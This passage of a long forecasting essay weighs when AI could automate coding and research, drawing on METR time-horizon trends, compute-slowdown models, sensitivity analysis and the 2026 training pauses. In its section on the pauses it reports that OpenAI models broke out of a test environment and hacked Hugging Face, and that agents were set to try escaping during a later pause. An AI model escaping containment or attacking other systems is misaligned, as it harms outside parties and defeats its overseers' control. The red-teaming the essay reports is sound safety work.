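The rest of the delay to 2042 probably comes from slower growth in computing power and staff, which the AI Futures Project expects in later years, and perhaps from a higher threshold. Without curvature, more doublings remain when those inputs slow down, so the two delays compound. The starting point has also moved since then. Steady doublings every 4.5 months, Lifland's later estimate, would go from Claude Mythos Preview's four hours to ten years in late 2030. Someone who rejects curvature today has much less reason to expect AC in the 2040s than the reader's run suggested.

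### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rated them on a 16-point scale of "messiness". Second Thoughts notes that the tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found a fairly similar trend for its tidier and messier tasks, which is some reassurance, but the finding doesn't cover tasks that score above 8.

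*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to test models on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Choosing a research direction is much harder to check, so progress there may be slower.

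In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his argument on what happens inside AI companies. He uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic publishes less detail. He puts the horizon for 80% success on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR's trend implies horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

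Those expected horizons are estimates. METR hasn't measured every model at 80% success, so Naam used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI. Some of the gap may therefore come from error in the extrapolation.

Part of the gap also arises because METR timed skilled programmers who were new to each task. Naam accepts that a specialist might work up to ten times as fast, which could account for more than three of the five doublings in the OpenAI gap. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it delays a forecast by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. A forecaster who has already raised her threshold to allow for messy work, as Lifland did, shouldn't add that delay again.

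Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the data behind it:

| Human time for the task | AI success in March 2026 | AI success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures look better than one would expect from Naam's argument. In October, agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At the March success rate, the length of task they could do had more than doubled in seven months.

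The measured speed of progress depends on the success rate used. A simple S-shaped curve through the two figures for each month puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curves to tasks far shorter than the ones in the table. But the October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, and the small change since March shows how he can find slow progress in data that also contain rapid improvement at the 50% success rate.

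Agents had become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at some short ones, probably because the kind of task matters as well as its length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that often fails at one kind of work, even on short tasks, will have a short 80% horizon however well it does at other kinds, so a single horizon is a poor summary of its ability.

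The best reply to Naam's claim about growth is OpenAI's own warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, describes this caveat. If staff gave better agents harder work, the success rates would understate the improvement. If staff learned which jobs agents do well and stopped giving them the rest, the rates would overstate it. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

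The OpenAI data give the AC forecaster a reason to lower the 60% she gave the real-work condition, which requires the horizon on a company's own coding tasks to be at least as long as on METR's. OpenAI's tasks include research as well as coding, but their 50% horizon of about two hours is far shorter than the working week measured on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 1,920 hours in late 2030, more than two years after the date METR's trend gives.

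## If compute slows or developers pause

The trend calculations so far all assume that whatever drives time horizons up will keep growing at the same pace. Computing power is the most obvious driver, because AI companies have bought far more of it every year. They can't do that indefinitely, and in 2026 some of them also chose to pause parts of their training. To fill in the AC table's delays for compute growth and long pauses, the forecaster needs to know how strongly progress depends on compute and how much a pause stops.

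### How the horizon depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. A company that stopped adding compute for experiments would still find better algorithms, but more and more slowly.

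Horizon growth = *s* × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

Growth in algorithms = *r* × growth in experimental compute

If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, these combine into:

Horizon growth = *s* × (1 + *r*) × growth in total compute

Growth here means doublings per year. The constant *s* measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute when algorithms stay the same, and *r* measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute alone makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If *r* is 0.95, a figure they use in an appendix, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as total compute. That fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the horizon and total compute grew at nearly the same rate.

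They infer that *s* is constant because time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which couldn't have happened if *s* had been changing. If *s* and *r* keep their past values, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

### The projected delay

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the past and future compute of one company, OpenAI. They estimated its past research spending from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the compute that serves customers. They converted dollars into operations partly by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them. For the future, they used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate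 after that. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

| Horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the steady trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Longer tasks have longer delays because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown begins. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also lengthens the delay, because the 80% horizon is always shorter and needs more doublings to reach the same task length.

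The first two rows also show that each doubling takes about 19 months in the slow phase. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so going from one to the other takes two doublings. At the old rate of seven months each, these would take 14 months. The slowdown adds two years, for a total of 38 months.

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, puts spending by 2030 at $750 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put the total at $856 billion. If the July plan means 43% more research compute in every year than the February plan, the model's horizon is 37% longer at any given date, which brings milestones forward by about eight months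 in the slow phase.

The paper's projections are even older. A 2025 headline in The Information gave OpenAI's computing costs as $350 billion. Raising each year's figure in proportion, so that the total is $856 billion instead, would bring the slow-phase milestones forward by about 21 months and remove almost half of the four-year delay. The two totals may not cover the same costs or years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

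The effect of extra spending also depends on when it happens. Extra spending in 2027 lifts the horizon early but doesn't make it grow any faster later, whereas extra spending in 2030 raises the final growth rate, which the model then extends indefinitely.

The plans may also be too optimistic. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI's disclosed agreements add up to $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. If spending levelled off in 2031, only better and cheaper chips would keep compute growing. But a count of signed contracts will always tail off, because OpenAI hasn't yet signed all its contracts for later years.

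The bigger change since the paper appeared is that the best models reportedly reached a one-week horizon in November 2026. The paper's steady trend reaches that horizon around 2028, and its slowed path about two years later. The table below therefore applies the same slowdown to the newer trend, starting at 40 hours in mid-November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At the start of 2028, growth slows by the same proportion as in the paper, which lengthens the doubling time to about 9.6 months.

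| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2028 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | June 2027 | June 2027 | None |
| 1,920 hours (the AC example) | July 2028 | June 2029 | 11 months |
| Ten years | July 2029 | February 2032 | 31 months |

In the original calculation, the slowdown delayed the one-month horizon by four years. That horizon now arrives before the slowdown starts, if the recent pace lasts until 2028. A slowdown in 2027 would cause more delay. Even so, forecasters shouldn't reuse the four-year delay in a forecast that starts from today's horizons.

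### How well the premises hold up

Compute and time horizons rose together, but so did staff numbers and investment, so we can't tell from the trend alone that compute was the cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore studied two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used much the same methods but varied the compute. Across 30 data points, a single value of *s* accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training.

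That supports the model only weakly, because two families is a small sample and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. The gains from compute also seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues let *s* decrease to match this pattern, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, which would put that horizon around 2035. After the progress of 2026, that version of the model looks much too pessimistic.

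The premise most open to doubt is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so effectively that progress keeps speeding up without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their projections would stop applying once this feedback loop began. METR found that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that labour, including AI labour, already matters. But the finding doesn't show that progress could continue for long on a fixed stock of chips.

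An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model, with their number growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Calculating with the appendix's figures, the cut would be only about a third if AI made the research workforce grow as fast as compute has grown, and the workforce kept that pace when compute growth halved. But AI researchers also need chips, so a real shortage would slow the growth of that workforce too, and the cut would be between a third and a half.

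### Power, chips, construction and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data and the time it takes to pass information through ever larger models. It estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. In a later article, which Whitfill and colleagues cite, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because lead times, the waits between committing money and having a working data centre, were getting longer.

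Longer lead times slow growth only if they keep getting longer. If every data centre opens six months late, the growth curve shifts six months later and then continues at the old rate. If each larger data centre is delayed more than the one before, the rate falls. For example, a company whose compute used to grow tenfold in two years might now need three. Its growth rate would be a third lower, so under the model a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would double every 5.4 months.

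| Input | Fixed delay | Slower growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | One site waits for its grid connection | New power plants can't keep up with new data centres |
| Memory chips, which feed data to AI processors | A new factory opens late | Output grows more slowly than demand, year after year |
| Construction | Builders finish one site late | Each larger site takes longer to build |
| Finance | A funding round closes late | Investors won't pay for ever larger budgets |

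The failures in the last column also tend to affect more companies. A late building delays the company that planned to use it, which may have other sites, while a shortage of memory chips or electricity affects every company that needs them.

Bernstein's estimate assumes that every contract goes to plan. The firm warned that late construction, cancelled projects and changes to hardware orders could reduce or delay the spending. It saw little short-term risk for the large cloud companies, but more for specialist suppliers that rely on expensive borrowing if compute stops being scarce. The scarcity may be starting to ease. A headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates accompanied The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

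OpenAI's finances depend heavily on sales growth. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that the company will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to about $70 billion, OpenAI would be $35 billion short of its plan and would have to raise more money or spend less. It is now seeking $20 billion from investors, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. These figures don't show that OpenAI's compute growth has slowed, but they make finance the condition to watch in 2027, because a company can cut next year's orders much faster than a national electricity shortage can develop.

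A forecaster should check whether a model already includes slower compute growth, as the AI Futures Model does, before adding a delay for it. That model's compute projections might even be too low, because the AI Futures Project hadn't updated them between December 2025 and August 2026, while Halstead had become more optimistic about AI investment.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its later *Path to Astra* says its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.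 Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape and fixed the weaknesses they found.

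Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

| Company | What it delayed | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
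| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Some weeks, until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September; GPT-6.2 came out on November 17 |
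| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

Two of the six rows concern releases. A company that holds back a model can usually keep using it for its own research, so progress towards AC continues while customers wait. For GPT-6.1, the wait was also short, at nearly two months according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

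The condition in the AC table allows a leading company to stop training and using its most capable models for up to three months during 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. If it paused for that long in each of the two years, it would lose 50 days and still meet the condition. More pauses are quite likely. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the company's fixes.

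Outsiders can't easily check how long a pause lasts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The post's author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk.

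### How far a pause moves the date

Amodei calls a six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its rivals and Lifland is estimating when the capabilities arrive. Capabilities can slip by less than pretraining does because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use better methods, and the company can keep improving its existing models.

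A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that the six-week delay to the start date understates the slowdown, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move could matter more than the delay, since it would slow capabilities work for as long as it lasts.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland modelled both, assuming the longer one starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

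| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Two or three days for dangerous capabilities in general | |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every model, each time interrupting the process by which that model speeds up work on the next. This is also why it delays TED-AI more than SAR. Even the longer wait would leave SAR in 2027 for a forecaster who expected it by the middle of that year. This sort of rule needs its own row in the AC table, because the table's condition on long pauses would not cover a company that kept training its models and using them for other work.

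Safety measures can also slow research even if developers don't pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Even if that applied to all of a company's research compute, the company would lose only about a quarter of a doubling, once. At recent growth rates, that is a delay of less than a month in the compute model.

### One company or the whole frontier

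AC arrives when the first company builds it. If only the leading company pauses, the delay is the length of the pause or its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader would reach AC in March 2028 and its nearest rival in May. A six-week pause by the leader moves the date to mid-April, but a six-month pause moves it only to May. A six-month pause by the rival doesn't change the date.

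Rivals may also change their pace. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company loses customers, investors and researchers every week it holds back, and that OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A pause by one company could therefore lead a rival to speed up, though it could also make it easier for the rival to justify slowing down. The releases of late 2026 give little sign that rivals are slowing down. Zvi's *AI #196* lists new models that OpenAI and Google released in the weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

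A law would apply to every company in its jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of ability appears in a particular jurisdiction. The jurisdiction matters because American companies, by Amodei's estimate, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By the same rule as for companies, a two-year pause in the United States alone would delay AC there by two years but worldwide by a year at most, unless China also slowed down or relied on American progress to keep up.

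### Removing the assumption of no slowdown

The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves all this out of its forecasts, so a reader who wants a prediction has to add it back, which first requires defining a slowdown. The project's word "substantial" is too vague to tell whether the 11-day pause counts. A usable definition might be "measures that delay the first company to reach AC by at least three months".

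Suppose a forecast gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown. A reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown by that definition, and that AC would then have a 20% chance of arriving by that date. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

This calculation assumes that slowdowns are equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, which is doubtful. OpenAI paused in the summer because its models had become capable enough to hack other companies, and faster progress would probably cause more such incidents. Suppose instead that the chance of a slowdown is 35% if AC would otherwise arrive by the deadline and 10% if it would not, which keeps the overall chance of a slowdown at 25%. If a third of the slowed cases still make the deadline, as before, the chance of AC by the end of 2028 falls to 46%. The difference is larger for earlier deadlines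 if the fastest progress is the most likely to alarm companies and governments.

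## Finding which assumptions matter most in a full model

The uplift model has three inputs, so a forecaster can change each one by hand and see how the date changes. Full timelines models have many more inputs, and the effect of changing one often depends on the values of others. Sensitivity analysis has several methods for finding the inputs that matter most, and these can rank the same inputs differently.

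### From one input at a time to all of them at once

In the simplest test, the forecaster gives every input a central value, a low value and a high value. She runs the model on the central values, then moves a single input to its low and high values while the others stay put. This gives two dates for each input. A tornado chart draws each pair of dates as the ends of a horizontal bar, with the longest bar at the top, so the stack narrows towards the bottom like a tornado. For the uplift model, the earlier figures give these bars:

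| Input | Range | AC arrives between | Length of bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present uplift | 1.2 to 4 | September 2027 and May 2029 | 19.6 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | November 2027 and February 2029 | 14.4 months |
| Threshold | 10 to 32 | December 2027 and September 2028 | 9 months |

A long bar can mean that the date responds strongly to the input or just that the forecaster chose a wide range. If she narrowed present uplift to between 1.6 and 2.5, its bar would shrink to 6.6 months and drop to the bottom of the chart. To compare inputs fairly, she should use equally likely ranges, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile of each.

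Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only together. Suppose a company can reach AC by scaling up today's training or by finding a new learning method. AC arrives in 2028 if at least one route works and in 2036 if both fail. If the forecaster starts from the case where both work and blocks one route at a time, the date stays at 2028, so both bars in the tornado chart have zero length. But if each route independently has a 50% chance of failing, there is a 25% chance that both fail and AC arrives eight years late.

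A Monte Carlo simulation reveals that risk because it varies all the inputs at once. The forecaster specifies a range for each input and which inputs tend to move together. In this example, the simulation gives a 75% chance of 2028 and a 25% chance of 2036, but it doesn't show which input causes the late dates.

To find out, she can fix one input of the simulation at a chosen value, let the others vary, and record the average or median date. She then repeats this with other values. The average date is 2028 when the scaling route works and 2032 when it fails, because the new method still succeeds in half of those cases. This effect did not appear in the tornado chart.

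Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, turn such results into shares of the total uncertainty. The first-order index of an input X is:

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

T is the arrival date, E[T | X] is the average date when X has a given value, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the average date is 2028 or 2032 depending on the scaling route. Both are two years from the overall mean of 2030, so their variance is 4. Dividing that by 12, the variance of all the dates, gives the scaling route an index of one third. The new method's index is also one third. The remaining third is the interaction, the part of the variance that neither input explains alone. A total-effect index adds an input's interactions to its own effect, so it is two thirds for each route.

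First-order indices can also miss important assumptions. Suppose there are two kinds of chip and two kinds of software, each suited to a different chip, and all four combinations are equally likely. AC arrives in 2028 if a company's software suits its chips and in 2036 if it doesn't. Knowing only the kind of chip or only the kind of software leaves the average date at 2032, so both first-order indices are zero. Changing one input at a time would reveal the eight-year difference.

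Sobol indices need a lot of runs. A common method takes N × (*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more, so a model with 33 inputs often needs 35,000 or more. Sobol indices also work poorly on arrival dates if some runs never reach the milestone, which makes the variance infinite, or if a few runs reach it centuries late and dominate the result. The forecaster can avoid this problem with dates by analysing a yes-or-no outcome instead, such as whether AC arrives by the end of 2028.

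### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it reaches AC. In the second, AI acquires research taste until it reaches SAR. In the third, AI researchers improve AI without needing humans, which may or may not lead quickly to superintelligence. The same equations apply throughout:

Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

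Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β determines how much harder improvements become to find. When software efficiency doubles, researchers need twice the effort to keep it growing at the same rate if β is 1, but only 23% more if β is 0.3.

The model uses the time horizon in one place, to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The developers convert METR's trend into a relationship between horizon and effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think AC requires. As effective compute approaches the estimated level, AI does a growing share of coding tasks and human coders concentrate on the rest.

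More coding labour raises experiment throughput, but with diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of coders achieves about as much as doubling their speed, and experiments still need computing power. Research taste multiplies the value of each experiment. The developers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, and that AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Better research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute and so improves AI's taste further.

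The developers published what they describe as a basic sensitivity analysis, and they made the most influential inputs the five main sliders on the model's website. The date of AC depends most on how quickly the doubling time shrinks (the curvature discussed earlier), the present doubling time and the horizon AC requires. These shifts give an idea of their size:

| Change | Inputs used | AC arrives |
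| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Kokotajlo's | 2029 |
| Remove the curvature | Kokotajlo's | 2034 |
| Remove the curvature and use a four-month doubling time | Kokotajlo's | 2030 |
| Remove almost all the curvature | Website's | January 2040 |
| Raise the present doubling time to 9.5 months | Website's | December 2039 |

Raising the required horizon to the website's maximum wasn't enough on its own to delay AC until 2040. With about half the curvature removed as well, AC arrived in July 2038.

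A reader noticed that reducing the curvature also lengthened the gap between AC and superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. This was puzzling because the time horizon is supposed to matter only until AC arrives. To test whether curvature affected the gap directly or by delaying AC, one of the developers delayed AC to the same date by using a longer doubling time instead. The gap was four years and two months in both cases, so curvature had affected it by changing when AC arrived. A later AC probably lengthens the gap because the model has computing power growing more slowly by 2040.

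The time from AC to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. In 17% of all simulation runs, taste improved fast enough, without more chips or better coding, that each doubling of AI's research speedup took at most about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. Short timelines and fast takeoffs therefore go together in this model, partly because its developers correlated the inputs for coding and taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that shorter timelines should mean faster takeoffs, since an AC that arrived later would have far more computing power.

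### METR's simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the researcher Thomas Kwa cut the number of inputs from 33 to eight. He objected to how much the AI Futures Model depends on time horizon, since the curvature input alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. His model leaves horizons out and works directly with *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

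Research output = (L / (1 − *f*))^α × C^ζ

Growth rate of S = research output / S^β

*f* = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^*v*)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute, and *v* measures how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Humans work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 50%, the same staff cover half as many tasks and the labour on each doubles.

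Kwa gave every input a range, sampled each one independently and found a median date of mid- or late 2032 (METR gives both) for 99% automation. He then fixed each input at a series of values while the others varied. Two inputs mattered much more than the rest: β, the diminishing returns to software research, and *v*, the speed of automation.

At the start of 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of his range for *v* and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 years at the slow end.

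The range for β, from 0.3 to 1, matters because software efficiency grows so much. Once software is 100 times as efficient, a given amount of research produces a quarter of the original growth rate if β is 0.3 and a hundredth if β is 1. Even so, fixing β at 0.9 moved the median only to 2034. Kwa found that a date after 2036 would require both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation.

The relative importance of labour and compute had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating 99% of tasks makes labour 100 times as effective but raises research output only 2.5-fold. Most of the growth in output comes from more compute and hiring.

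Kwa meant some of his assumptions to be conservative. In his model, AI never reaches 100% automation, superhuman research taste gives no separate boost, and doing more of one task can't compensate for slowness in another. He spent about 15 hours on the model and put little weight on the exact date. When an AI Futures Project forecaster objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, Kwa agreed that his own view was more uncertain.

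They also disagreed about whether using coding uplift instead of horizons would make forecasts more precise. Kwa argued that automation must be rising fast. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, which corresponds to 37.5% automation in his model, and assumed at most 20% a year earlier. Extending that rise along the S-shaped curve gives 99% automation in late 2031. But the 1.6 came from the AI Futures Project's website and was out of date. The correct figure, 1.8, moves the date to early 2030. That correction is smaller than the uncertainty in most uplift studies, yet it shifts the date by 20 months. This supports the forecaster's view that uplift doesn't yet make forecasts much more precise.

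### Amdahl's law

Kwa's formula for labour is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that benefits, and *s* is the factor by which that part speeds up. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 9% of the original total time, and the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 19% of the original time, a speedup of only 5.3. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the speedup would be only tenfold.

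This is a serious problem for forecasts with very large speedups. The forecast behind AI 2027 started from an estimate that humans working without AI or more computing power would take well over a century to reach superintelligence. It shortened that to a few years by assuming AI speeds up research 5-fold, 25-fold, 250-fold and eventually about 2,000-fold. A 2,000-fold speedup is possible only if less than 0.05% of the work is still done at the old pace.

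One critic described AI 2027 as a bet against Amdahl's law. AI research includes running experiments, cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities. Suppose there are 200 of these, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI can't speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the total speedup can't exceed 100-fold.

AI 2027 had anticipated a simpler form of this objection. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up, progress can more than double if AI chooses much better experiments. Amdahl's law limits how fast people can finish a fixed list of tasks, but choosing better experiments shortens the list. The critic replied that this argument works for two factors that multiply each other but may not work for dozens of different activities, some of them unavoidable.

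A researcher gave the more effective reply by pointing to the definitions. AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at essentially every part of the job while running 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for each human. Even an activity that gains nothing from extra copies goes 30 times as fast, so no unautomated work remains to slow down the rest. An AI 2027 author endorsed this answer, while admitting to great uncertainty. The critic accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones.

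That moves the objection to an earlier point in the forecast. If AI has to be good at every part of AI research before it counts as a superhuman researcher, reaching that milestone may take longer than the authors estimated. The definition also can't remove physical limits, since experiments still need chips and time. The December 2025 model accounts for these limits with an input for how fast research would go if coding labour were unlimited. The developers' 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed, so they considered both a severe bottleneck and almost no bottleneck plausible.

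The Anthropic figures given earlier roughly illustrate how much bottlenecks still matter. If AI really had made staff 12 times as productive but overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that AI had sped up about 45% of what determines the company's progress.

Bottlenecks could also remain after AI can do all the research. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on millions of virtual researchers, which argues that limits on how much work they can do in parallel could delay runaway progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a number *r* to measure the returns to software research once AI has automated it. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The AI Futures Project uses a formula in which each doubling takes 6% less time than the last if *r* is 1.1 and 8% more if *r* is 0.9.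 A forecaster who tested only values between 1.1 and 1.3 would see the explosion's speed vary but miss the possibility that no explosion happens.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

Older models show how well this kind of analysis works. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast AGI by estimating how much computing power it would take to train and when a company could afford that much. Her report is called *Biological Anchors* because she based several of her estimates of the computing power needed on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. Her median forecast was the early 2050s.

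AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how far off that date was, but most forecasts are now much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that many of the premises held up well. AI improved mainly through more computing power and better use of it, progress was fairly smooth, and Cotra's estimates of spending growth and the falling price of computation were close.

The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%, a tripling. Combined with a smaller error in computing power, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap.

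A simple calculation shows why growth mattered more than the biological estimates that critics attacked. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude of computing power. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would cover it in 11.7. At the slower rate, a tenfold error in the computing power AGI needs would move the date by less than two years. Growth rates vary over time in Cotra's model, so this calculation doesn't reproduce her median, but growth still matters more than the biological estimates.

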